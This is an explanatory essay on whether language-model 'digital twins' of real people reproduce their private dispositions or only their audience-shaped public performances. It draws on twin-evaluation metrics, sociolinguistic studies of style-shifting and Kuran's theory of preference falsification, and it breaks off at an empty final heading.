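# Do AI simulations of specific people capture their dispositions or only their public performances?

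## What a simulation of a specific person is and how it is scored

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer as a specific real person, using data about that person. Engineers first used the term for computer models of physical products and systems. Survey researchers now want these language models to fill in questionnaires in place of the people they copy, and some people want one to stand in for themselves. The Straits Times, in *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), described how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. Allaire first used it to draft text and then let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees.

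A twin simulates one individual and is meant to answer new questions as that individual would. A persona is a model instructed to answer as a type of person, such as a churchgoing retired man from Ohio, and researchers judge it by how well it matches such people as a group. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, point out that a researcher can combine twins to simulate any group but can't split a persona into its individual members. They also concede that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so every twin leaves something out.

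What it loses may depend on whom the person was talking to. Suppose a woman called Joan works in a city's transport department. On social media, she argues for charging drivers to enter the city centre. At work, where her manager dislikes the idea and half the team likes it, she says it depends on the details. When the city holds a referendum, she votes against the charge in the polling booth. Which of these positions should a model of Joan reproduce?

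What a twin of Joan should reproduce depends on its use. A twin that drafts her next post should sound like her earlier posts, and one that sits in for her at a staff meeting should probably hedge. A pollster needs the twin to predict that she will vote no, and anyone who lets a twin decide for Joan needs it to reproduce whatever in her led to that vote. But there is no record of her vote, so developers can't include it in the model's data or check the model's answer against it. They have to build and grade the twin on something else.

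### Dispositions and performances

A disposition is a tendency to judge, feel or act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) gives the example of an irascible man, who would become angry if provoked. Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998) treats believing something as being disposed to act in a fitting way when the occasion comes up. On the simplest analysis, x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if x would do M if C came about. On that analysis, Joan was disposed to vote against the charge before anyone had called a referendum.

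The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples, one of which fits Joan rather well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass inside protective packing. The glass won't break when struck, yet many philosophers want to say that it is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing merely masks this disposition. The presence of colleagues and followers might similarly mask Joan's disposition to oppose the charge. But for the philosophers Choi and Gundersen, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. It is disposed to break when struck without packing, which is a different property. By the same reasoning, Joan is disposed to oppose the charge in a booth and to support it in front of her followers, and neither disposition is more real than the other.

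A performance is speech or conduct shaped by how it will look to a particular audience. It need not be insincere. Erving Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), called performers "sincere" if they believe in the impression they give and "cynical" if they don't. Joan told no lies and may well have believed every post as she wrote it. But she picked arguments her followers would like, about clean air and faster buses, and left out her own drive to work, which mattered more when she voted.

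So the same behaviour can be both a performance and something Joan is disposed to do, as when Joan argues for the charge in front of followers. The more precise question about twins is whether data from some circumstances let a twin predict what the person does in others. A twin that captured only performances would match Joan when the audience resembled the one in its data, but make errors when the audience changed.

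### Three ways to build a twin

To simulate a specific person, builders adapt a general language model using that person's data. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: putting the data in the prompt, retrieving parts of it as needed, and fine-tuning the model on it.

With the prompt method, the builder pastes the person's data into the text that the model processes before each question, along with an instruction to answer as this person. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) uses whole transcripts of two-hour interviews, about 6,500 words per person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead turns each participant's questionnaire answers into a long text. If the prompt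 already contains the answer to a test question, the model can copy it, so Park and colleagues removed each survey question from the input before asking the simulation that question.

Ten years of messages may be too long for a prompt, and most of them have nothing to do with the question. Retrieval software therefore turns each stored passage and the question into lists of numbers that roughly represent what they are about, and puts only the passages that best match the question into the prompt. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one volunteer's archive of 72,652 messages and retrieved up to five passages per question. The choice of passages matters a good deal for someone like Joan, because a question about the charge will tend to retrieve her posts about it, and the twin will then answer from what she told her followers.

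Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights step by step so that, given messages Joan received, it predicts replies closer to the ones she sent. The weights then encode her habits, so the model doesn't need a passage to supply them. Guo and colleagues used a lighter form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, because full fine-tuning on the archive had made the model substantially worse.

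Fine-tuning can also mean training on other people's data. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions, then gave it the data of a person who was not in the training set. This fits the model to how people's life stories relate to their survey answers, rather than to anyone's voice. Builders also combine methods. Wellyanto and colleagues combined prompting with retrieval, and Guo and colleagues combined retrieval with fine-tuning after finding that fine-tuning helped more with chat style and retrieval more with opinions.

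### Whom the data were for

Each kind of data had an audience when the person produced it.

- Public text is words for a broad or unknown audience: posts, speeches, articles, podcast interviews. Joan's posts belong here.
- Private text is words for a few known people, such as messages to friends or remarks in a closed meeting. Joan's hedging at work belongs here, which is a reminder that private text has an audience as well, sometimes one with power over the speaker.
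- An interview for research has an interviewer and, behind the interviewer, a research team. The interviewer in Park and colleagues' study was an AI voice system, and participants knew this before they began.
- A questionnaire goes to researchers who are strangers, usually for pay. Toubia and colleagues paid $37 for about two and a half hours of answers. Their questions included a 13-item scale for social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself in a way that looks good, so the designers clearly did not assume that strangers get unvarnished answers.

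The boundary between public and private text is not always clear in practice. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) separate a public "social persona", which they test on Chinese microblog posts, from an "interpersonal persona" of private dialogue. For the interpersonal persona, they used Telegram channel messages from users active in at least three channels. A channel with other members is much less private than a conversation with one friend. Allaire's internal communications also fall in between if some of them were written for the whole company.

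None of these sources shows what a person chooses when no one else can find out, as in a secret ballot. The closest is probably a choice that requires the person to give something up. Park and colleagues had participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share, and compared the simulations' choices with theirs. Even then, the researchers could see what each participant chose.

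### Accuracy and correlation

Researchers score a twin by asking the person and the twin the same questions. Individual-level accuracy starts from the gap between the two answers:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap ÷ range of the scale)

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) calculates accuracy by dividing the gap between a person's answer and their digital twin's answer by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so if Joan answers 5 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Accuracy ranges from 0, for the largest possible gap, to 1, for a perfect match. The paper then averages the scores of everyone who answered the question.

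If four people answer 3, 4, 5 and 4, and a model predicts 4 for each of them, the gaps are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Dividing by 6 gives 0.083, so the accuracy is 0.917. The model has no information about any of the four and can't show how they differ, but it scores well because their answers are close together. Picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random would score about 0.70 on these four people on average, and Peng and colleagues got 0.629 for random answers across their own questions. An accuracy of 0.7 therefore means little unless we know what guessing would have scored.

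Correlation across people fills the gap. For one question, it measures how well the twins' answers track which people answered higher and which lower. It runs from 1, when the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in step with the people's, through 0, when there is no relation, to −1, when they move in exactly opposite directions. If every twin gives the same answer there is no variation to compare, and the formula ends up dividing by zero. Peng and colleagues count that case as 0. Here are three sets of twins for the same four people:

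| Twins' answers (the people said 3, 4, 5, 4) | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.917 | undefined, counted as 0 |
| 4, 5, 6, 5 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 3, 4 | 0.833 | −1 |

The twins that answer 4, 5, 6, 5 are each a point too high but put everyone in the right order, while the twins that answer 5, 4, 3, 4 reverse the order. Both sets are equally accurate, and the twins that give everyone the same answer are more accurate than either. Accuracy and correlation can also differ this way in real data. On one question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues found that replacing a demographic sketch with a person's full questionnaire record raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907 but raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555.

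Which measure matters more depends on the use. A campaign that wants to know which voters are wavering can use twins whose scores are all one point too high, because the voters are still ranked correctly. Someone who lets a twin accept or refuse offers needs the scores themselves to be accurate, because the decision depends on how high the score is.

Some studies report a different correlation, calculated across questions for one person at a time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes both kinds. The correlation across questions can be high because nearly everyone rates certain things high and others low, and a twin that only follows this common pattern will correlate with almost anybody. The two kinds of correlation are therefore not comparable. Peng and colleagues raise this difference in method when they set their own correlations beside the much higher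 ones that Park and colleagues had reported.

### The test-retest ceiling

People do not reproduce their own answers perfectly, so a twin should not be expected to either. Toubia and colleagues asked their participants 88 questions a second time, at least two weeks after the first, and scored the two sets of answers against each other as they would score a twin's answers against a person's. The average accuracy was 81.72 percent. This is the test-retest ceiling, which is taken as the best score a twin can be expected to reach.

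Many papers then divide the twin's accuracy by the ceiling. Toubia and colleagues' twins scored 71.72 percent against a ceiling of 81.72 percent, which gives about 88 percent. With this ceiling, the division multiplies every score by 1.22, good or bad. Random guessing got 59.17 percent on the same questions, which becomes 72 percent after the same division. It seems fairer to ask how much of the distance from guessing to the ceiling the twins covered, which is 12.55 of 22.55 points, or 56 percent. The 88 percent figure is correct, but on its own it is likely to give readers too good an impression.

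Park and colleagues use a stricter measure of accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twin scores only if it picks the same option as the person. The problem remains, because giving every participant the sample's most common answer is right 59.3 percent of the time. A rule that treats everyone as the same person therefore scores 75 percent after dividing by the retest figure of 79.5 percent.

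A model can also exceed the ceiling. If the four people from the example answer again two weeks later with 4, 5, 5 and 3, their answers differ from the first round by 1, 1, 0 and 1, which gives a test-retest accuracy of 0.875. The model that always predicts 4 scored 0.917. Dividing 0.917 by 0.875 gives it 105 percent of human consistency, even though it uses no information about any of them.

The ceiling corrects for people whose answers waver, but not for people who consistently say one thing to researchers and do another in private, because a retest puts the same question to the same person in front of the same audience. If Joan says in a March survey that she somewhat favours the charge and says so again two weeks later, her consistency on that question is perfect. A twin that gives the same reply then gets full marks, regardless of how she votes.

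There are four views of what a twin of Joan would capture. The first is that public words are performances, so a twin built from her posts copies what she does for her followers and misses how she would judge or act. The second is that public words reveal lasting dispositions, because a person's stable traits and values show in what she publishes, whoever the audience is. The third, more radical view is that Joan has no self independent of her audience to copy, only the ways she is with followers, with colleagues and alone in a booth. The fourth is that current simulations capture little of the individual, whatever data they use.

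## How one speaker's language changes with audience and setting

The first three of these views differ on how much a person changes with the audience. Sociolinguists have been measuring one part of that change since the 1960s by recording the same person in several situations and counting how often the person uses each of two competing forms, such as "them" and "dem". They call it style-shifting when a speaker's pronunciation, grammar or wording changes from one situation to another.

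### New Yorkers talking and reading aloud

New Yorkers in the mid-twentieth century sometimes pronounced the r in words like "beer" and "board" and sometimes dropped it. William Labov suspected that the choice depended on the situation, whereas the linguist Hubbell had called it "a matter of pure chance" in 1950. Labov tested his idea on the Lower East Side of Manhattan in 1963 and 1964, and *The Isolation of Contextual Styles* (Labov, 1972) explains how he got several kinds of speech from a single interview.

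Labov tracked five sounds: the r after a vowel, which carried prestige when pronounced; the opening sounds of "thing" and "then", which could come out close to t and d; and two vowels. For most of the interview people answered questions, and Labov called this careful speech. They then read aloud two stories, then lists of words, and finally pairs such as "dock" and "dark", which many New Yorkers distinguished only by the r, if at all. Each task drew more attention to pronunciation than the one before.

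Casual speech was much harder to get, since few people talk to a stranger with a tape recorder as they talk to their families. Labov counted a passage as casual only if it came from one of five situations:

- talk before, after or during a break in the formal interview
- talk to someone else, in the room or on the telephone
- long digressions that didn't answer a question
- childhood rhymes and the rules of games
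- the story of a time when the speaker expected to be killed

For Labov to count a passage as casual, the speaker's speed, pitch, volume or breathing also had to change at that moment, or the speaker had to laugh. He couldn't use pronunciation to identify casual passages because pronunciation was what he wanted to compare.

Labov's question about nearly being killed led Eddie, the oldest of six brothers, to speak less carefully. He had been reserved until then. While training at a maritime school, he had been up a mast when the wind rose and his safety rope broke. He began the story in his usual careful style, but then started to sweat and breathe heavily, and told Labov that he had been unable to "touch nuttin'" afterwards. With an effort, he returned to his careful style to finish the story.

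Josephine P., a 35-year-old receptionist at the department store Saks Fifth Avenue, was lively and talkative throughout her interview, and an ordinary dialect survey would have accepted all of it as her natural speech. Over coffee afterwards she talked about her dead father and complained about the neighbours, and her pronunciation was quite different:

| Situation | r pronounced, % | "thing" score | "then" score |
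|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0 | 40 | 34 |
| Careful | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Reading stories | 23 | 5 | 9 |
| Reading word lists | 53 | not measured | not measured |
| Reading word pairs | 50 | not measured | not measured |

On the "thing" and "then" scales, 0 means a standard th every time and 200 means a t or d every time. The counts behind these figures are small. Josephine P. had only 18 chances to pronounce an r in casual speech and 4 in the word pairs, so a difference as small as the one between 53 and 50 means nothing. The overall direction is more trustworthy, because Labov found it in one speaker after another. Doris H., for example, pronounced none of her r's in casual speech and all of them in the word pairs.

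### The observer's paradox

In *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*, Labov described the recorded interview as the main way to get a large body of reliable speech from one person, but also as public speech, which people monitor and control because someone is there. Linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them but can only find out by observing, a problem he called the observer's paradox.

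Dolly R. seemed relaxed and informal while Labov interviewed her about what "smart" and "intelligent" mean. When a cousin telephoned for family news, Labov went to another room and, without her knowledge, left the tape running. Her grammar, intonation and pronunciation on the telephone were so different that, Labov reported, most listeners could hardly believe it was the same woman. Even her laugh changed, and the one she had used with him sounded forced by comparison. He concluded that for some speakers even the best interview techniques get only part of the way to everyday speech.

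The techniques for eliciting casual speech also produce little of it. In a random tenth of the adult interviews, 29 percent of the talk met Labov's definition of casual speech and 71 percent was careful. The two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used to build their simulations are therefore probably mostly careful speech, even if the participants felt at ease.

### The same news for two audiences

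Labov's interviews can't isolate the effect of the audience, because reading a word list differs from casual conversation in many ways at once. Isolating it would take one person doing the same task with the same material for different listeners. The New Zealand linguist Allan Bell found almost exactly this in 1974 recordings of Auckland radio stations.

Bell (1984), in *Language style as audience design*, compared how four newsreaders spoke on YA and ZB, two stations run by New Zealand's public broadcaster. YA had the higher-status audience, and newsreaders might alternate between stations during the day. Bell measured how often they pronounced a t between two vowels like a d, so that "writer" comes close to "rider". All four did this more on ZB, even though the topics, studio and task were the same on both stations, and sometimes the news items were too.

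Newsreaders on the same station also sounded unusually alike, and the station predicted this feature better than the individual reader did. A twin trained only on someone's YA bulletins would therefore capture a good deal about YA but rather little about that person.

The newsreaders on YA moved towards Received Pronunciation, a British accent that was further from the way their own audience spoke. Bell recounts in *Leaving Home* that the broadcaster modelled YA, its prestige network, on the BBC's overseas service. He explains the readers' accent by saying that the audience expected competent newsreaders to sound like that. The readers couldn't hear their listeners, so they had to go by an idea of what those listeners wanted. Joan is in the same position when she posts to followers, most of whom she has never met.

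### One speaker and many listeners

John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox compared several interviews with one African American teenager, whom they called Foxy Boston. In general, she used more features of African American Vernacular English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with African American interviewers than with a white one. This pattern is consistent with her adapting to her audience, but in one interview with African American interviewers she used considerably fewer of these features. Rickford and McNair-Knox suggested that Foxy, who was attending a mainstream high school at the time, was modeling her speech on that of people who weren't present.

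This explanation may well be right, but an absent group can be used to explain almost any result that the people present don't explain. Two interviewers also always differ in more than race, for instance in how well they know the speaker, so a handful of interviews isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

Nikolas Coupland studied speech to many more listeners, recording a travel agency assistant as she served clients from six occupational classes. He concluded that her pronunciation indicated a client's occupation almost as well as the client's own pronunciation did. Professionals pronounced the t between vowels like a d about 0 percent of the time, and unskilled workers did so 80 percent of the time. The assistant did so 26 percent of the time with professionals and 67 percent with unskilled workers.

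Bell reworked Coupland's figures to measure how far the salesperson shifted her speech toward her clients'. With clients from classes below her own, she covered on average about 55 percent of the distance between her usual speech and theirs. With clients from classes above her own, her shifts were slight and went in the client's direction only about half the time. Bell pointed out that a salesperson has a strong reason to win clients over. This limits what her case can show about people who aren't selling anything.

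Interviewers also change how they speak. Peter Trudgill measured his own speech in ten interviews he conducted in Norwich, England. He used a glottal stop for t, the catch in the throat in some British pronunciations of "butter", between 30 and 98 percent of the time, and his rate followed the interviewee's. An interview transcript therefore partly records how two people adjusted to each other. An AI interviewer may adjust less, but the person it questions is still speaking to a particular listener.

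Unlike Coupland, Robert Podesva let the whole setting vary. For *Phonation type as a stylistic variable* (2007), he studied Heath, a gay medical student in his mid-twenties whom he had known for six years. Heath carried a small recorder when Podesva was not present. Podesva then analysed half an hour from each of three situations: a barbecue with four close friends, a telephone call mainly with Heath's father, and a meeting with an elderly patient who had Parkinson's disease.

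Podesva studied how often Heath used falsetto, the very high register that men's voices can jump into. In one sentence at the barbecue, Heath's voice peaked at 347 hertz, while an average man speaks at around 100. Because no single acoustic measurement separates falsetto from ordinary voice, Podesva identified it by ear and had a second trained listener check 139 syllables; they agreed on 94 percent. Heath used falsetto in 9.07 percent of his utterances at the barbecue, less often on the telephone and least often with the patient. A difference that large would come up by chance less than one time in a hundred.

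### Attention, audience or identity

Labov's own explanation was attention. He proposed that all these styles lie on one scale according to how closely speakers monitor their speech, with casual talk at one end and word pairs at the other. He drew on an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, who played noise through headphones so that people couldn't hear themselves, and sometimes turned them away from the interviewer. For one man whose style changed sharply, Labov counted how often the th in words like "then" was standard. Bell later added estimates for words like "thing":

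| Standard th, % | Facing the interviewer | Facing away |
|---|---|---|
| "then" words, no noise | 82 | 78 |
| "then" words, noise | 69 | 65 |
| "thing" words, no noise | 96 | 72 |
| "thing" words, noise | 86 | 77 |

Noise reduced the man's use of standard forms in "then" words by 13 points, while turning away reduced it by only 4. In "thing" words, turning away made a difference of 24 points without noise and 9 with it, while noise had inconsistent effects. Bell concluded that losing sight of the listener mattered more, on balance, than losing the sound of one's own voice. One man's th sounds seem weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since noise had the larger effect on "then" words.

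The newsreaders are a better argument against explaining changes in speech by attention alone. They probably didn't concentrate harder on YA's news than on ZB's, day after day. Even if they did take more care for a more demanding audience, the audience would explain the care. Bell more or less accepts this, treating attention as at most a mechanism through which the situation affects speech.

In his theory of audience design, Bell argued that speakers shift style mainly in response to who is listening. The person addressed has the most influence, followed by others in the conversation and then by people who merely overhear. Some evidence for this ranking comes from Derek Bickerton's recordings of a Hawaiian man nicknamed Sailor, who spoke both a local creole and something closer to standard English. Compared with his talk to a close friend, three features of Sailor's speech moved towards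 standard English by an average of 62 percentage points when Bickerton interviewed him directly, and by 29 when Bickerton merely joined Sailor's group of friends.

Screenwriters appear to know this too. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding*, analysed 350,842 lines of television dialogue and found that the presence of people who weren't being spoken to shifted the talk from a personal register to a social one. Scripted dialogue shows how writers expect people to behave, so it is weaker evidence than a recording of Sailor.

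The topic of conversation also affects how people speak. Coupland's travel assistant changed her t sounds by 31 percentage points between work topics and other topics with the same colleagues, compared with 55 points across her different clients. Bell argued that topics affect speech through the people we associate with them, so someone discussing education starts to talk as if to a teacher. This is hard to test. In Ellen Douglas-Cowie's study of a Northern Irish village, one speaker changed several sounds by only 2 to 9 points for an English stranger, but by 19 to 34 points when the topic changed. Bell regarded this as ordinary individual variation, which is plausible, but a simulation of a specific person has to reproduce such individual differences.

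The remaining explanation is that speakers actively use style to present themselves in different ways. Wolfram and Schilling (2015) describe how a young woman from Northern California might use her style to come across as a serious student, a flirtatious date or a caring daughter. Podesva argued that falsetto sounds expressive and that Heath used it to play a "diva" among his friends, and perhaps also as part of a gay identity. Comparing the settings can't prove this, because the barbecue differed from the clinic in audience, topic and task. Podesva's better evidence is the conversation around each use of falsetto. Heath's friends were there for the whole half hour, but he used falsetto in about one utterance in eleven. Their presence might explain why he used more falsetto at the barbecue than at the clinic, but not why he used it in those particular utterances.

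Bell's account allows for such choices, which he called initiative shifts because speakers change the situation rather than respond to it. The travel assistant, for example, began to speak more like one client when her own manner changed from offhand to helpful. In Bell's view these shifts "are not predictable, but they are interpretable". A listener can work out what the assistant was doing, but could not have known beforehand that she would do it.

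All three explanations are probably partly right. *Is Sociolinguistics Lacking in Style?* (1999) objects to treating style as a single dimension, because factors a researcher has deliberately ignored may undermine any explanation. Audience design seems to best explain how a speaker talks on average, while identity seems to best explain particular moments. The choice between explanations matters for a twin. If Labov is right, each speaker has a relaxed everyday style, which he called the vernacular, and better data would get closer to it. If Bell is right, a twin needs information about who is listening to sound like the person. And if speakers often choose a style to change the situation, some of their speech would remain unpredictable even with complete information about the audience.

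### Front and back regions

Erving Goffman distinguished front regions, where people perform for an audience, from back regions, where they prepare the performance and can drop it because the audience can't see them. For a restaurant's waiters, the dining room is a front region and the kitchen is a back region. Labov wanted to hear back-region speech, such as how people argue with their wives and scold their children "as soon as the door is closed behind us". He found that casual speech came most often at the end of an interview, when the interviewer had packed up the equipment and had one hand on the doorknob.

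Behavior in the kitchen doesn't necessarily show the real person, because it has an audience too. The waiter has colleagues there, and Dolly R. was on the phone with her cousin. Coupland's travel assistant dropped the h from words like "house" at most 35 percent of the time with any class of client, and 60 percent of the time when she discussed work with her colleagues. Her speech to colleagues was freer but still adapted to them. Goffman noted that the same room can be a front region at one time and a back region at another.

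During the 1976 presidential campaign, as Bell retells it, Jimmy Carter gave a deliberate, guarded interview to Robert Scheer of *Playboy*. As he was leaving, he added some remarks about lust in much coarser language, with phrases such as "shack up with". The remarks suited a chat with Scheer but not the voters who later read them, and many of his supporters were upset. Someone building an AI simulation of Carter would find the remarks in a magazine and might treat them as public text, like his speeches. To know what kind of performance they were, the builder would need to know whom Carter had in mind when he spoke.

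### What stays constant

Despite this shifting, people remain quite easy to tell apart. Bell collected results from many cities and found that one person's speech nearly always varies less across situations than speech varies between social groups in the same place. He argued that this is because speakers borrow their styles from other people but adopt them only partly. One exception is a study of Tehran, where social groups differed by at most 17 percentage points on one vowel, while speakers shifted it by 94 between situations. Bell suspected that strong customs of deference produced the extreme shifts.

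Two of Labov's New Yorkers show both how stable a speaker is and how misleading one sample can be. Bennie N. was a truck driver who had left high school after a term, and Miriam L. was a lawyer. Both pronounced more r's as the situation became more formal. Bennie N. pronounced none in conversation and 33 percent in word lists, while Miriam L. pronounced 32 percent at her most casual and all of them in word pairs. Judged only by his r's, Bennie N. reading a word list would sound about the same as Miriam L. speaking casually. The th in "thing" separates them, because she used the standard form every time and he rarely did in casual talk.

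Programs that identify authors rely on the same principle and combine many features of a text. Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Sociolinguistics*, list author identification among the tasks of computational stylometry, the modelling of writing style, alongside detecting plagiarism and guessing an author's characteristics. Identification is harder when the register changes, register being the variety of language that goes with a situation. A program that has seen only Joan's posts and must pick out her messages to her sister can't use hashtags or talk of clean air, which are particular to the posts. It needs habits that appear in both, perhaps in her punctuation or her small connecting words. A feature can distinguish authors very well within one register but be useless across two, much like the r's of Bennie N. and Miriam L.

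There are also limits to how far people can change their speech on purpose. Labov asked several speakers to reread a passage and pronounce every r. Warren M., a social worker who had trained as an actor, pronounced 68 percent of them at first and reached 90 percent when he read very slowly, but fell to 56 percent when he read fast. A ten-year-old girl went from 14 to 64 percent, and Labov thought only the very young could alter their pattern radically. So part of a person's style is a habit they can't drop for a new audience. Speakers still make choices within those limits, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this freedom makes it harder to predict how someone will sound in a randomly chosen context.

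### When the form changes and the judgement doesn't

All of this evidence is about how people speak. Labov counted r's, Bell counted t's and Podesva measured falsetto. None of them asked a speaker the same question in front of two audiences to see whether the answer changed. Suppose Joan tells her sister "I'm votin' against it" and tells a pollster "I'm voting against it". A sociolinguist would record a typical style-shift, though Joan's opinion and vote would be the same.

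The newsreaders Bell studied changed their pronunciation between stations while reading the same kind of news. We can't tell from this what they thought of the news.

A person's outlook can also change without much change in their speech. Steve K., a 25-year-old copyreader's assistant whom Labov interviewed, had studied philosophy for four years, left without a degree and become a follower of the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich. He had come to reject his college ambitions and the way he believed he had talked then, and wanted to "go back to Brooklyn". He told Labov that he used to pronounce all or most of his r's. When Labov asked him to do it again, he failed twice, then pronounced 33, 45, 61 and finally 69 percent of them. He admitted that he had probably never pronounced that many at college. Labov concluded that his speech had stayed much the same through a profound change of outlook. A model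 that had learned only how he spoke would have missed that change.

Opinions may shift in a similar way. People who adjust their vowels to win approval have the same motive to adjust the opinions they express, and Bell thought that audience design also affected forms of address and even the choice of language. But pronunciation doesn't commit a speaker to anything. Joan can drop a g for her sister without having to defend it later, whereas if she states a view on the charge, she may have to defend it at work. That might make her more cautious about changing her views to suit her listeners, or more inclined to hide them. We can't tell which from the sociolinguistic studies.

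Even proof that people state different opinions to different audiences wouldn't show how they act when they have to choose. Joan's hedging at work may not have affected how she voted. The fact that a twin sounds like someone is therefore weak evidence that it will judge like them. To find out whether judgements change with the audience, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question in front of different listeners, then compare the answers with a choice those people made in private.

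## The view that public words record performances

Speakers can change their pronunciation from one audience to the next, and according to the performance view, they also change the opinions they state. On this view, what Joan says about the driving charge depends on who will read or hear it, so a twin built from her public text learns positions she chose for her followers.

An audience can distort the record of someone's opinions through selection, where she never voices some of her views, or adjustment, where she voices a view in altered form, usually softer or stronger than she holds it. Joan did both. She never posted about her own drive to work, and she told her colleagues that the charge "depends on the details" when she was against it.

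Selection and adjustment cause different problems for a twin. If Joan never mentions immigration, the model has to infer her view from her other opinions and from what people with such opinions tend to think, and the inference may be right. If she posts a softened view, the post looks like excellent evidence, but copying it more faithfully makes the model more likely to misrepresent what she actually thinks.

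### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known theory of adjustment to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) recounts that in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found the country stable and the Shah's position very secure. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put the movement down. Kuran argues that many Iranians hid their dislike of the regime as long as the opposition looked weak.

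Kuran defines a person's private preference as the position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference as the position she conveys to others. Preference falsification is conveying a public preference that differs from the private one. In his later book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he describes the private preference as what someone would express "in the absence of social pressures", which makes it a disposition.

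In Kuran's model, the government's programme sits at 0 and the opposition's at 1. Each person has a private preference x somewhere between them and declares a public preference y. The benefit she gets from declaring y is

benefit = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is reputation, the rewards and punishments that come with being known to hold y. It grows with the share of people who back the same side. N is integrity, which is greatest when she declares what she believes and shrinks as her declaration moves away from her belief. To keep the model simple, Kuran assumes everyone ends up declaring for one side or the other, so y is either 0 or 1.

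Suppose that reputation and integrity count equally and both rise linearly. A person then declares for the opposition when her private preference for it plus the share of people she expects to support it exceeds 1. Someone with a private preference of 0.7 who expects 20 percent support has a total of 0.9 and declares for the government. If she comes to expect 40 percent, her total rises to 1.1 and she changes sides, though her private preference has not changed. Her switch adds to the opposition's visible support, which may bring over someone at 0.6, and then others. A regime can therefore lose most of its public support without anyone changing their mind.

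A twin trained on this woman's statements from before she switched would be a loyal supporter of the government, and so would a twin of someone at 0.1, who really does support it. Private preferences still have some influence in the model, because falsifying them is harder the further a person's public position is from their private one. Kuran uses this to explain why the Shah's keenest supporters held out longest. But a builder would know the order in which people switched only after the revolution.

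Iran is a better illustration of the theory than a test of it, because from the outside, a population that had hidden its opinions for years would look much like one that changed its opinions quickly. Testing the theory requires some measure of what people think when they are not under pressure to hide it.

### What people report about themselves

Asking people directly is one way to get such a measure. *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) cites a poll in which 62 percent of Americans agreed that the political climate stopped them from saying things they believe because others might find them offensive. The Econlib post reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88 percent of whom said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. The interviewers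 asked whether students had "ever" done this, so a single occasion was enough for a yes. One reader of the post wondered whether the 88 percent figure might itself reflect preference falsification, a fair question about any answer given to an interviewer.

Neither figure distinguishes between people staying silent and people adjusting the opinions they express. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 American social media users and interviewed 20 of them. They chose one well-known issue from each of six areas: politics, social justice, health, the environment, technology and religion. For each issue, they asked participants whether they would post an opinion. Those who would post gave both their true opinion and the one they would express, on a scale from −3 to 3.

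Wang and colleagues measured adjustment by subtracting the strength of the public opinion from the strength of the private one, ignoring the sign of each. Someone with a private opinion of −3 who posts −1 scores 2, which means they softened their opinion. Someone with a private opinion of −1 who posts −3 scores −2, which means they amplified it.

On average, participants agreed that their public opinions differed from their private ones and that they felt drawn to conform. A minority, 29.23 percent, reported amplifying their opinions in public. One man said he had posted strong statements about Black Lives Matter because his friends expected them, although he had no strong opinion. Another participant posted mild versions of their opinion on Palestine for fear of being called antisemitic. Someone building a simulation therefore can't correct for performance by assuming that everyone is more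 extreme than they sound, because an assumption that improved the simulation of the second participant would make the simulation of the first less accurate.

Wang and colleagues then examined which circumstances were associated with silence and which with a gap between private and public opinion. A number above 1 in the table means the outcome becomes more likely as the factor increases, and a number below 1 means it becomes less likely.

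| Factor | Staying silent | Larger gap when posting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of connections thought to agree | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| How often the person posts | 0.58 | 0.98 (could be chance) |
| Number of connections | 1.21 | 1.09 (could be chance) |

People who thought that few of their connections agreed with them were more likely to say nothing and, if they did post, to alter their view. People with large audiences were also more likely to say nothing, but not clearly more likely to alter their view. The effect of audience size on silence is less simple than the table suggests, because people with more connections post more often, and frequent posters are less likely to hold back.

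Participants were less willing to give their true opinion in the areas they rated most divisive, such as politics. Within each area, however, those who saw it as more divisive were slightly more willing to do so, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.31. Perhaps people who notice that a subject is divisive often care about it.

All these findings are self-reported. Wang and colleagues didn't look at anyone's posts, and participants may not know or admit how much they adjust what they post. Their "true" opinions are also the ones they were willing to give researchers. The design excluded complete reversals, so someone like Joan, who posts in favour of the charge and votes against it, couldn't have appeared in the results.

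### Answering in public and in private

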